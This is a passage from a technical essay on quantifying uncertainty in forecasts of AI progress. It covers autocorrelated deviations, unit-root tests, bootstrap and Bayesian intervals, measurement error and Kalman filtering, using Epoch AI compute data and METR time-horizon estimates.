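Ten models that share a deviation provide less information about the trend than ten independent models. In the simplest description, each deviation equals a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new independent shock:

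uᵢ = ρ·uᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ

This is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). For a reasonably long series, the usual standard error of the slope is too small by a factor of about:

√[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

The factor is 1.7 when ρ is 0.5 and 3 when ρ is 0.8. Thirty models then provide about as much information on the slope as ten independent models in the first case and three in the second. The next table applies this to the 30-model example at a lead time of six years, keeping the standard deviation of the deviations at 0.3 OOM.

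| Correlation between successive models (ρ) | 95% interval from the usual formula | 95% interval needed | Parameter share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.82 OOM | ±0.82 OOM | 48% |
| 0.5 | ±0.77 OOM | ±1.09 OOM | 71% |
| 0.8 | ±0.64 OOM | ±1.45 OOM | 84% |

As the correlation rises, the correct interval widens, but the usual formula gives a narrower one. The noise term at six years hardly changes, because even a deviation with ρ = 0.8 has faded by then. Nearly all the extra variance comes from uncertainty in the slope, so a forecaster who ignores correlation will underestimate parameter uncertainty in particular.

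The doubling time of 6.8 months has a confidence interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. If successive deviations had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to about 5.5 to 8.8 months, and at a correlation of 0.8 it would widen to 4.9 to 11.2 months. These correlations are illustrative, but an interval from ordinary regression is right only if the correlation is zero.

Repeated attempts at one task are also correlated within a single model's score. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so repeating a task adds less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

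### Why a test cannot settle the question

A unit-root test, such as the Dickey–Fuller test, is a statistical test of whether shocks last. Its null hypothesis is that they do, and the evidence against it is a tendency for the series to return to its trend line. In a short series this evidence is usually weak even when the tendency is real, so failure to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence that shocks last. For example, if a deviation takes two years to shrink by half, a six-year record contains too few departures and returns to distinguish a slow return from none.

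Farmer and Lafond did not rely on such tests because most of their technology series were much too short, often only 15 or 20 points long. Counting models by month instead of by year helps little, because the record still covers the same few years.

A chart can hint at whether shocks last or fade. Course notes from Southern Methodist University describe data that turn only slowly around the trend line as a sign of lasting shocks. But correlated shocks that eventually fade can produce the same pattern. *‘Weak’ trends for inference and forecasting in finite samples* (Chevillon, 2004) found a continuum in small samples between trends with lasting shocks and trends with fading ones.

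Unit root tests can still be useful for choosing a forecasting model. Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, simulated trending series of 25 to 1,000 observations, with correlations of 0.5 to 1 between successive deviations from the trend. They compared always using a random walk, always using a trend with AR(1) errors, and choosing between the two with a Dickey–Fuller test.

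When the sample was small and deviations were persistent, the random walk often forecast better even though it was the wrong model. Estimates of ρ from small samples tend to be too low, and occasionally one exceeds 1, which makes the forecast diverge. The random walk avoids both problems by fixing ρ at 1. Using the test to choose the model was at least about as accurate as always using the random walk for almost all sample sizes and lead times. On short series, this was because the test rarely rejected lasting shocks, so the two strategies usually gave the same forecast. Diebold and Kilian's advice for annual data covers series of 40 to 160 observations, far longer than any record of frontier AI.

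### Reporting both models or modelling the correlation

Since forecasters cannot tell from the data how long shocks last, they can publish both intervals, which in the running example are ±0.8 and ±2.0 OOM at six years. Readers can then see how much of the stated precision depends on an assumption that can barely be tested with the data. In a real application, the forecaster would estimate K and σ separately from the same series. The central forecasts would also differ if the latest model was far from the line.

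The alternative is a trend with autocorrelated errors, which lets a deviation fade gradually. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) sets out a procedure for energy data that also works for AI series:

1. Fit an ordinary regression line and calculate the residuals.
2. Check whether successive residuals are correlated, either with a Durbin–Watson test or by plotting their correlation at each separation.
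3. Estimate ρ from the residuals.
4. Recalculate the uncertainty with a correlation of ρ^|i−j| between observations i and j, for both the fitted line and the future deviations.

AI models appear at irregular intervals, so the correlation should depend on the time between two releases and not on their order.

The forecast k steps ahead is the trend line plus ρᵏ times the latest deviation. With ρ = 0.8 and five models a year, a model 0.3 OOM above the line raises the forecast for one year ahead by 0.1 OOM and for two years ahead by 0.03 OOM. The noise variance is σ²·(1 − ρ²ᵏ), which starts small and levels off at σ² as k grows. Near-term forecasts therefore behave like those of a random walk, and distant ones return to the trend line.

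This model's accuracy depends on its estimate of ρ. Short series tend to give low estimates, which make the model's intervals too narrow. In Clements and Hendry's simulations with a true correlation of 0.9 and fewer than 50 observations, the random walk produced more accurate forecasts than the correctly specified trend model, which had three parameters to estimate instead of one. A forecaster with a short series can instead calculate intervals for several plausible values of ρ, including values close to 1.

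Past technologies give some reason to put more weight on lasting shocks. Farmer and Lafond report that a random walk model predicts technology costs more accurately on average than regression on time, especially at short lead times. The regression interval for AI compute is therefore better read as the width that would apply if every deviation disappeared before the next model. That is unlikely, because models share chips and a record stands until it is broken.

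## Estimating slope and noise from a short series

A forecaster who has decided how long shocks last still has to estimate the slope and the size of the noise, usually from a few years of data. A record of frontier AI that starts in 2020 contains about six yearly changes, which is enough for a rough estimate of the slope but only a very uncertain estimate of the noise.

### How uncertain the noise estimate is

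If the yearly changes are independent and normally distributed, the estimated noise K̂ and the true noise K are related through a chi-square distribution. Farmer and Lafond use this standard result to derive their forecast errors:

(m − 1)·K̂²/K² ~ χ²(m − 1)

Six yearly changes give five degrees of freedom, for which the middle 95% of the chi-squared distribution lies between 0.83 and 12.8. The 95% confidence interval for K therefore runs from K̂·√(5/12.8) to K̂·√(5/0.83), or about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

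| Yearly changes | 95% interval, as a multiple of K̂ | Interval if K̂ = 0.3 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 1.9 OOM |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 0.19 to 0.74 OOM |
| 16 | 0.74 to 1.5 | 0.22 to 0.46 OOM |
| 33 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.24 to 0.40 OOM |

The intervals extend further above the estimates than below them because noise can easily look small over a few years by chance. With six yearly changes and lasting shocks, the standard deviation of a three-year forecast is 2.12·K. It could therefore be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.56 OOM, or a factor of 2.5 to 36.

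Monthly data would improve the estimate of the noise but not of the slope. Six years contain 72 monthly changes, which would narrow the interval for the noise to between 0.86 and 1.2 times the estimate, but only if the monthly shocks are independent. If good months tend to follow good months, monthly changes understate how much the series moves in a year. Errors in the recorded values make them overstate it.

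### How the slope interval depends on the window

A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI estimated how fast training compute grew across 333 notable models, meaning models that were highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, were historically important or had many users. From 2010 to May 2024, the estimated slope was 4.1-fold growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.7 to 4.6. For models released since February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4-fold, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

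On a logarithmic scale, the interval for the short window is about nine times as wide as the interval for the long one. Most of the difference comes from the lengths of the windows, which cover 2.3 and 14.4 years. The standard error of a regression slope is inversely proportional to the span, so with equal numbers of models and equal scatter, the short window would give an interval 6.4 times as wide. It also contains fewer models, which can account for the rest.

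If either growth rate continued for three years, the long window would imply 51-fold to 97-fold growth, and the short window 3-fold to 1,600-fold.

Epoch AI took the agreement between the estimate of 4.4-fold a year and earlier estimates as a sign that the trend had held. The recent models were weak evidence for this, because even if growth had slowed to 2-fold a year or sped up to 8-fold, an interval this wide would still have contained the old rate about 70% of the time.

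The number of models matters too. When Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, it estimated growth of 10.9-fold a year, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6. It preferred the estimate of 5.3-fold a year from all of OpenAI's top models.

### Bootstrapping a trend

Epoch AI calculated these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples models:

1. Fit a line to the logarithm of training compute for all n models.
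2. Draw n models at random from the list, with repetition. Some models appear several times, and on average about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Fit a new line to the drawn models and record its slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Sort the recorded slopes. The middle 90% of them form a 90% confidence interval.

In another analysis, which splits compute growth into its causes, Epoch AI drew 500 such samples. The median slope was 4.17-fold a year, and 80% of the slopes lay between 3.74 and 4.62. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 samples for routine use, so that two people analysing the same data get nearly the same interval. Extra samples reduce the randomness of the simulation but add no information about the trend.

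This procedure gives a confidence interval for the slope, not a prediction interval, because no step adds the deviation of a future model from the line.

The procedure also takes the list of models as given. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found growth of 5.3-fold a year (interval 4.9 to 5.7) for models that were among the ten largest at release. That interval does not overlap with the one for all notable models over the same years. Missing data also changes the estimate. Epoch AI's separate slopes for chip speed, number of chips and training time multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, below the 4.17-fold measured directly, because different models lacked data for different factors.

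Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow when the sample is small. Hesterberg writes that bootstrapping "does not overcome the weakness of small samples". Residuals from a fitted line are smaller on average than the true deviations, because the line was chosen to fit those same points. Intervals taken from the middle of the sorted bootstrap results also ignore uncertainty about the size of the scatter. For a line fitted to five models, a bootstrap that resamples residuals would give a 90% interval only a little more than half as wide as the one from Student's t distribution.

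### Resampling residuals and blocks

When a sample contains few models, resampling them at random may leave out all the early ones. The resampled data then cover a shorter span than the real data, so their slope is much less certain. The **residual bootstrap** avoids this by keeping every release date. It calculates each model's residual, its distance from the fitted line. It then gives each date a new value equal to the line plus a residual drawn at random from the whole set, and refits the line.

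If the true trend is curved, the residual bootstrap treats the curvature left over from a straight-line fit as random scatter. If early models scatter more than recent ones, drawing residuals from the whole set gives recent dates too much noise. Hesterberg suggests drawing each residual from models with nearby dates in such cases.

Both versions assume that deviations are independent. If neighbouring deviations are correlated, drawing single points scrambles their order and destroys the correlation, so the standard error is wrong even in a very long series (Politis 2003, *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis*).

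The **block bootstrap**, which Künsch introduced in 1989, draws runs of consecutive observations instead of single ones. For a series with a trend, the forecaster removes the trend, draws blocks of b consecutive residuals, joins them until they fill the original length, adds the trend back and refits the line. *Box-Cox and Loess-based decomposition bootstrap*, by Bergmeir and Petropoulos, provides software that does this with a smooth curve as the trend.

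Choosing the block length is difficult because short blocks break up the correlation that the method is meant to preserve, while long blocks leave few separate pieces to draw from. For 30 models whose successive deviations have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the slope should be about three times the usual figure. Blocks of five would raise the usual figure by a factor of only about 1.9. Blocks of ten would raise it by about 2.3, but the record contains only three separate blocks of that length.

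If shocks last, the residuals around a fitted line have no stable pattern for resampling to preserve, so the forecaster should resample yearly changes instead. This can make the interval for the growth rate much wider. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. If shocks were lasting and six yearly changes gave K̂ = 0.3 OOM, the interval would be 2.8 to 8.8.

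### Simulating a full prediction interval

To get a prediction interval, the simulation has to draw the parameters and then draw future shocks. For a random walk with drift, each run has four steps:

1. Draw a noise level K by dividing (m − 1)·K̂² by a random value from the χ²(m − 1) distribution and taking the square root.
2. Draw a slope b from a normal distribution with mean b̂ and standard deviation K/√m.
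3. Draw one shock for each future year from a normal distribution with standard deviation K.
4. Start from the latest value and add the slope and that year's shock for each year in turn.

After 10,000 runs, the middle 95% of the simulated values at each date form the prediction interval. The forecaster can switch off parts of the simulation to see what each contributes. The next table shows the results for a slope of 0.7 OOM a year, K̂ = 0.3 OOM, six yearly changes and a lead time of three years.

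| What the simulation draws | 95% interval for growth | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only | 2.1 ± 0.72 OOM | 24 to 660 |
| Shocks only | 2.1 ± 1.02 OOM | 12 to 1,300 |
| Slope and shocks | 2.1 ± 1.25 OOM | 7 to 2,200 |
| Noise level, slope and shocks | 2.1 ± 1.64 OOM | 3 to 5,400 |

In this simple case the t distribution gives the same answer as the full simulation. Simulation is more useful when no formula exists, for example when the noise is skewed or the slope may change.

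If shocks fade, each run samples a trend line from one of the bootstraps above and adds a single deviation for the forecast date. If deviations are correlated over time, the run should simulate them forward from the latest observed deviation.

The "bootstrapped" prediction interval in much forecasting software is different from a bootstrap of the trend. The software builds future paths by drawing from past residuals but usually keeps the fitted slope fixed, so its interval covers noise but not parameter uncertainty, whereas a bootstrap of the trend covers only parameter uncertainty. With only six residuals to draw from, the software's simulated paths also can't include a yearly shock larger than the largest on record.

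### Borrowing a noise estimate from other technologies

A single short series gives a poor estimate of its own noise, so it helps to use data from other series as well. Farmer and Lafond had to do this for θ, the fraction of a shock that recurs a year later. When they estimated θ separately for each of their 53 technologies, eight estimates were at the limits of +1 or −1, which usually means that the estimation has failed. They used one value for all technologies, although they thought the true values probably differ, because a slightly wrong fixed value produces better forecasts than an estimate that varies widely.

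For K they kept separate estimates, but these followed a pattern, in that faster-improving technologies were noisier. With both quantities measured as yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost, the fitted line is:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

The line accounts for 87% of K's variance. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect such a relation. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

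On a base-10 scale, the constant becomes 0.009 and the coefficient stays the same. For training compute growing by 0.7 OOM a year, the line gives K ≈ 0.54 OOM. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the logarithms of both quantities. It matched the data less well and gives a K of only 0.31 OOM.

The two predictions differ so much because training compute lies far outside the range of the data. Its rate is 1.6 in natural-log units, while only five of the 53 technologies improved faster than 0.12, so the line's slope depends on a few points. If we refit the line to the published values without DNA sequencing, the coefficient falls from 0.76 to 0.57 and the prediction for training compute falls to 0.41 OOM.

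The selection of technologies also makes the relation look tighter than it is. A slow, noisy technology was unlikely to pass Farmer and Lafond's test for significant improvement. US corn, which failed the test, became about 2% cheaper a year, with yearly noise of about 17%. The line predicts noise of less than 4% at that rate of improvement.

The relation is also based on costs, which may behave differently from training compute. It has no equivalent for the Epoch Capabilities Index, because percentage growth is not meaningful in the index's arbitrary units. For training compute, the relation justifies a loose prior, meaning a probability distribution for what the forecaster believes before looking at the series. This prior might be centred on about 0.4 OOM, which suggests that the 0.3 OOM in the running example is more likely to be too low than too high.

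Suppose the forecaster gives this prior the weight of four degrees of freedom, compared with five for the six yearly changes. The combined variance is a weighted average:

K² = (5 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.4²)/9 ≈ 0.121

This gives K ≈ 0.35 OOM and narrows its 95% interval from 0.19–0.74 to 0.24–0.64. The three-year prediction interval hardly changes, from ±1.64 to ±1.67 OOM, because the noise estimate is higher, which offsets the effect of its greater certainty.

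### Combining a prior slope with a short series

A forecaster can treat the slope in the same way. Suppose the prior is 0.6 ± 0.2 OOM a year and the short series gives 0.7 ± 0.3, where both ranges are one standard deviation. This is close to the precision of Epoch AI's estimate for the period from February 2022 to May 2024. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each value by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

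slope = (0.6/0.2² + 0.7/0.3²)/(1/0.2² + 1/0.3²) = (15 + 7.8)/(25 + 11.1) ≈ 0.63

standard deviation = 1/√(25 + 11.1) ≈ 0.17

The prior gets 69% of the weight and the series 31%. Three years ahead, the slope error has a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, compared with 0.9 OOM using the series alone.

The prior must come from other evidence. Epoch AI's estimate for 2010 to 2024 already includes the recent models, so using it would count them twice. Epoch AI's 2022 analysis covered 2010 to 2022 and found growth of 4.4-fold a year, or 0.64 OOM, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.3. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.04 OOM. A prior standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, about five times as large, allows for the possibility that the slope has changed since.

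### Sharing information across laboratories and benchmarks

In the last example the forecaster chose the prior. A **hierarchical model** estimates at least part of it from a group of related series. It assumes, for example, that each laboratory has its own slope and that these slopes scatter around a common average with standard deviation τ. Each laboratory's estimate then moves towards the average, and the least certain estimates move furthest. If s is the standard error of a laboratory's own slope, the weight on its own data is:

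τ²/(τ² + s²)

Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for three laboratories show how this works. The standard errors in the table come from Epoch's 90% intervals. With τ set to an illustrative 0.1 OOM a year, the common average is 0.75 OOM a year.

| Laboratory | Own slope (OOM a year) | Weight on own data | Slope after pooling (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.72 ± 0.19 | 22% | 0.75 ± 0.11 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 72% | 0.71 ± 0.06 |
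| Meta AI | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 51% | 0.80 ± 0.08 |

OpenAI's slope estimate gains the most precision because its own data constrain the slope least. Three laboratories are too few to estimate τ, so the choice of τ still rests largely on judgement. The differences between the estimated slopes are no larger than estimation error alone would produce, so the true slopes could be identical or could differ by more than this example assumes.

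Pooling also works best when the errors are independent. The three laboratories bought similar chips and responded to each other's models, so their errors are probably positively correlated, and the pooled standard errors are too small. Their records start in different years, from 2012 for Google DeepMind to 2017 for OpenAI, so their slopes may differ because they cover different periods.

Benchmarks can share information in a similar way. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a model in which a general factor g influences an AI system's ability on each benchmark:

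f = γ·g + δ

Here f is the system's ability on one benchmark, γ is the strength of the link to the general factor g, and δ is the part specific to that benchmark. A forecaster can then estimate the trend on a new benchmark with only a few results mostly from g. The single capability scale of Ho and colleagues goes further by leaving out δ, and they suggest using it to forecast benchmarks on which few models have been tested. Such a forecast will fail if progress on the benchmark depends mainly on something specific to it, such as a new kind of training data.

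However, pooling benchmarks does not lengthen the record. Twenty benchmarks covering the same three years still reflect only three years of shocks to general progress.

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the true slope is 1.0 OOM a year and the forecaster combines a prior of 0.6 ± 0.2 with a series whose standard error is 0.3. The combined estimate will average only 0.72. Its typical error is still about 0.29, compared with 0.30 for the series alone, because the prior makes the estimate vary much less. But its 95% interval would contain the true slope only about 70% of the time.

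A narrower prior does much more harm. With a prior of 0.6 ± 0.1, the estimate would average 0.64, its typical error would rise to 0.36, and the 95% interval would almost never contain the true slope.

A forecaster is also unlikely to notice the mistake from a short series. The series would give an estimate of about 1.0, which is 0.4 above the centre of the wider prior. Even if that prior were right, the estimate would typically differ from its centre by √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, so a gap of 0.4 would not look unusual. Priors with heavy tails, such as a t distribution, lose influence when the data conflict strongly with them, but data this imprecise rarely do.

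The forecaster can at least show how much the result depends on the prior. With a series estimate of 0.7 ± 0.3 OOM a year, moving the centre of the prior from 0.6 to 1.0 raises the combined slope from 0.63 to 0.91, and three-year growth from about 80-fold to 530-fold. If the series had a standard error of 0.1, the same change would raise the slope only from 0.68 to 0.76.

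## Separating measurement error from irregular progress

The calculations so far have treated every recorded value as exact, but some of the scatter around a trend comes from irregular progress and some from errors in the records. Lasting shocks to progress add up, so their effect on a forecast grows with lead time, whereas an error in one model's record does not change the next model's true level. A forecaster who mistakes measurement error for irregular progress will therefore publish intervals that are too wide, especially at long lead times.

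### Using the time gap between models

The simplest model adds an error to the random walk with drift:

true level: y_t = y_(t−1) + b + n_t

recorded value: z_t = y_t + e_t

As before, b is the slope and the shocks n have standard deviation K. The measurement errors e have mean zero and standard deviation ω, and they are independent of each other and of the shocks.

Take two records g years apart and subtract the expected growth, b·g. The remainder consists of the shocks between the two dates and the two measurement errors:

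z_(t+g) − z_t − b·g = (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+g)) + e_(t+g) − e_t

Its variance is:

K²·g + 2ω²

A longer gap contains more shocks, but a difference between two records never contains more than two measurement errors. A plot of this variance against the gap is therefore a straight line. Its slope is K², and its intercept at a gap of zero is twice the error variance. With K = 0.3 OOM and ω = 0.2 OOM, the variances in squared OOM are:

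| Time gap | From shocks | From measurement error | Share from measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.02 | 0.08 | 78% |
| 1 year | 0.09 | 0.08 | 47% |
| 2 years | 0.18 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 4 years | 0.36 | 0.08 | 18% |

With real data the forecaster sees only the totals, and works backwards:

1. Estimate the slope and subtract the trend from every record.
2. For each pair of models, note the time gap and square the difference between the two detrended values.
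3. Average the squares for pairs with similar gaps.
4. Fit a straight line to the averages.

In the example, the total rises from 0.17 at one year to 0.44 at four years, or 0.09 a year, so K is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. Extending the line back to a gap of zero gives 0.08. The error variance is half of that, 0.04, so ω is 0.2.

Removing an estimated slope also removes some of the noise. If the slope is the average change from the first record to the last, the detrended difference between those two records is exactly zero. For a random walk recorded without error over a span T, the expected variance of the detrended differences at gap g is K²·g·(1 − g/T), which is half the true value when the gap is half the span. Forecasters should therefore rely mainly on gaps that are short compared with the span.

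The intercept also includes real variation that fades quickly. Suppose one model is unusually strong and the next falls back to the trend. The records would look the same if the first model had been ordinary and its tester had overrated it. To tell these cases apart, the forecaster needs separate evidence on the size of measurement error, such as the intervals METR publishes for each model.

### What the separation changes in a forecast

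Suppose the forecaster starts from the latest record and estimates the slope from the first and last records, which are m years apart. The variance of the error in the forecast of the true level is:

K²·(h + h²/m) + ω²·[(1 + h/m)² + (h/m)²]

The first part is the formula for error-free records. The second part comes from errors in the first and last records. An error in the last record changes both the forecast's starting point and its slope, while an error in the first record changes only the slope.

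With a six-year record and a lead time of six years, measurement error raises the standard deviation of the forecast error from 1.04 to 1.13 OOM. A forecaster who mistook measurement error for noise, and so used the standard deviation of the recorded yearly changes (√0.17 ≈ 0.41 OOM) for K, would calculate 1.43 OOM rather than 1.13.

Measurement error also makes successive changes negatively correlated (−0.24 in the example), because a recorded value that is too high makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small. Shocks that partly recur a year later, like those Farmer and Lafond found in technology costs, raise the correlation. The two effects can cancel, so a correlation near zero does not rule out either one.

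### The Kalman filter

The time-gap plot works best when all records are about equally accurate. The Kalman filter is a more general method that allows each record its own error variance. It goes through the records in date order and keeps a running estimate of the true level and of that estimate's variance. Each new record requires two steps:

1. **Predict.** Add the slope times the elapsed time to the last estimate, and add K² times the elapsed time to its variance. Call the new variance P.
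2. **Update.** Move the estimate towards the new record by the fraction G = P/(P + ω²). The variance then falls to (1 − G)·P.

With one record a year, K = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, P settles at 0.12 and G at 0.75. If a new model scores 0.4 OOM above the prediction, the filter raises the estimated level by 0.3 OOM and treats the other 0.1 OOM as measurement error. The forecast then starts from the estimated level instead of the raw record.

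The filter can also estimate K, ω and the slope. For any choice of these values, it gives a predicted value and variance for each new record, so the forecaster can look for the values that make the actual records most probable. In a short series, many combinations do this almost equally well, so it is better to fix ω using evidence about how the data were measured.

### How uncertain the records are

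Epoch AI grades its confidence in its training compute estimates, and a forecaster can assign a larger ω to a model with a lower grade. If the estimates at both ends of a six-year record each have an independent error of 0.3 OOM, a factor of two, they add an error of √2 × 0.3/6 ≈ 0.07 OOM a year to the slope, compared with 0.12 OOM a year from the shocks in the running example.

Many recent models have no training compute estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public records of 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 systems whose weights were not released, including every such system from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate. A series built from these records therefore becomes less representative of the frontier towards its end, and no value of ω corrects for that.

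METR calculates an interval for each model's time horizon by resampling tasks and attempts, as it does for its trend band. In a January 2026 note, METR put the usual 95% interval at about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to an ω of about 0.15 OOM. With a doubling time of 131 days, a twofold error equals more than four months of progress.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is much wider, covering 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at that rate. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is 8.5 to 55 hours, which covers about a year of progress. If we treat the Opus 4.6 interval as symmetric on a logarithmic scale, its ω is about 0.29 OOM. A Kalman filter with P = 0.12 would move its estimate 84% of the way to a record with METR's usual interval, but only about 60% of the way to the record for Opus 4.6.

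### Why intervals widen near the top of a test

To locate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often solves and tasks that it often fails. METR's set of 228 tasks contains none longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Because it failed few long tasks, METR has little evidence of where its success rate falls to 50%. The upper ends of both intervals lie beyond the longest task, so they depend on the assumed shape of the success curve. For the same reason, the narrower interval for Mythos Preview does not show that METR measured that model more accurately.

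When long tasks provide little evidence, easy tasks have too much influence on the estimated time horizon. METR showed this in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

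The ECI has the same problem when a benchmark is nearly solved. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the size of the problem with a simplified model of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would leave an uncertainty of 4 points. On an S-shaped curve, the rate at which the score p rises with capability is proportional to p·(1 − p). That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large at 95% as at 50%.

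Combining benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem, because a new model can score near the top of one and in the middle of another. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks. However, only the hardest few still distinguish frontier models from one another.

### Independent and shared errors

If measurement errors are independent, they partly cancel when a forecaster combines many models. Shared errors do not. For n models whose errors have standard deviation ω and correlation r, the variance of the average error is:

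ω²·[(1 − r)/n + r]

With ω = 0.15 OOM and 26 models, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.03 OOM if the errors are independent and 0.11 OOM if their correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.106 OOM, however many models METR tests.

METR tests all the models on its chart on the same tasks and measures their results against the same human times, so the models' results share many errors. An error that multiplies all time horizons by the same factor cancels out when models are compared, so neither the time-gap plot nor the Kalman filter can detect it. An error that grows steadily with task length changes the slope of the trend, and both methods include that change in their estimates of the slope.

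Such a tilt matters more when the data cover a narrower range of task lengths. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimates the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true range is 12.3 doublings, and growth over the whole range looks 8% too fast. If the same error builds up between 1-hour and 16-hour tasks, the trend shows four doublings where three occurred, and growth looks 33% too fast. The second case is a real concern because METR has no human completion times for most of its longer tasks and relies on estimates. In its January note, METR credits Tom Cunningham, a staff member, with pointing out that errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

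### How task choice and human times affect the estimates

In its March note, METR compares the main sources of error and judges the choice of tasks to be the largest. The next table gives the March estimates for recent models and one figure from the January note for the conventions used to calculate human times.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
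| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible | No |
| Conventions for human task times | A factor of more than 1.25 | No |

A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and for most models, leaving them out changes the time horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much the estimate depends on a few tasks.

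The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many tasks have only one or two. The errors do not fully cancel across tasks because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which raises the time horizons of the models that solve those tasks.

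METR estimated the size of this bias with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added different amounts of extra random error to the task times and refitted the time horizons for each amount. It then extended the resulting curve back to the point where the task times would contain no error. With METR's usual logistic model, this correction reduced the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain, because extra error had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the time horizon in others. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

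A correction that affects only the newest models changes estimates of recent growth much more than the long-run slope. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Growth from there to the uncorrected figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 implies a doubling time of about 142 days, and the corrected figure lengthens it to 156 days. Measured from GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, the doubling time lengthens from 3 months to about 4.5 months.

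The shape of the success curve has a similar effect. METR normally fits a separate steepness for each model. When it used one steepness for all of them, the curves predicted results on left-out task families better, and its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed in October 2026 that a common steepness predicts better on 11 of 12 measures. They then used a flexible curve, also common to all models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and predictions improved on all 12.

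That curve contains the flat stretch for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The usual straight line misstates the time horizons of all models in that range, so testing more models of similar ability would not reveal the error. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of tasks models can complete. Nguyen and Fithian add that the curve could have more flat or steep stretches beyond the length of METR's current tasks, which past data cannot reveal.

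### When the test itself changes

METR's change to a larger task set in January 2026 gave Costa a way to compare two versions of the same test. For seven models measured on both, Costa fitted this line:

log₂(new time horizon) = α + 1.206·log₂(old time horizon)

If the new tasks had only shifted every result by the same factor, the coefficient would be 1. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.02 to 1.39, and at the midpoint, two doublings on the old version correspond to about 2.4 on the new one. A forecaster who combines old results for early models with new results for later ones may mistake this difference for a change in the rate of progress. Using one version throughout avoids this mistake, but the slope still depends on which version the forecaster picks. Seven models are also too few to estimate the coefficient well, and the regression treats the old results as exact.

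Costa also found that METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These results are useful, but they are not independent confirmations of a trend because they share tasks and methods. Agreement between different measures can also be misleading. Lewis argues that the 2024 acceleration on both the ECI and the time horizon may come from a common measurement artefact, because the benchmarks depend heavily on the models.

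### The Bayesian version of the ECI

The ECI's original method fitted the single set of capabilities and difficulties that best matched the benchmark scores. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI replaced it with a Bayesian model. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026), the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The new version keeps the S-shaped relation between capability and score. It combines this item-response approach, which comes from educational testing, with Bayesian statistics, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page.

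A Bayesian fit produces many plausible sets of values instead of one. Each set contains a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. If a benchmark is harder than its best estimate, all the models that did well on it are more capable than they seem, so their capabilities rise together within a set. Separate intervals for each model would not show this connection.

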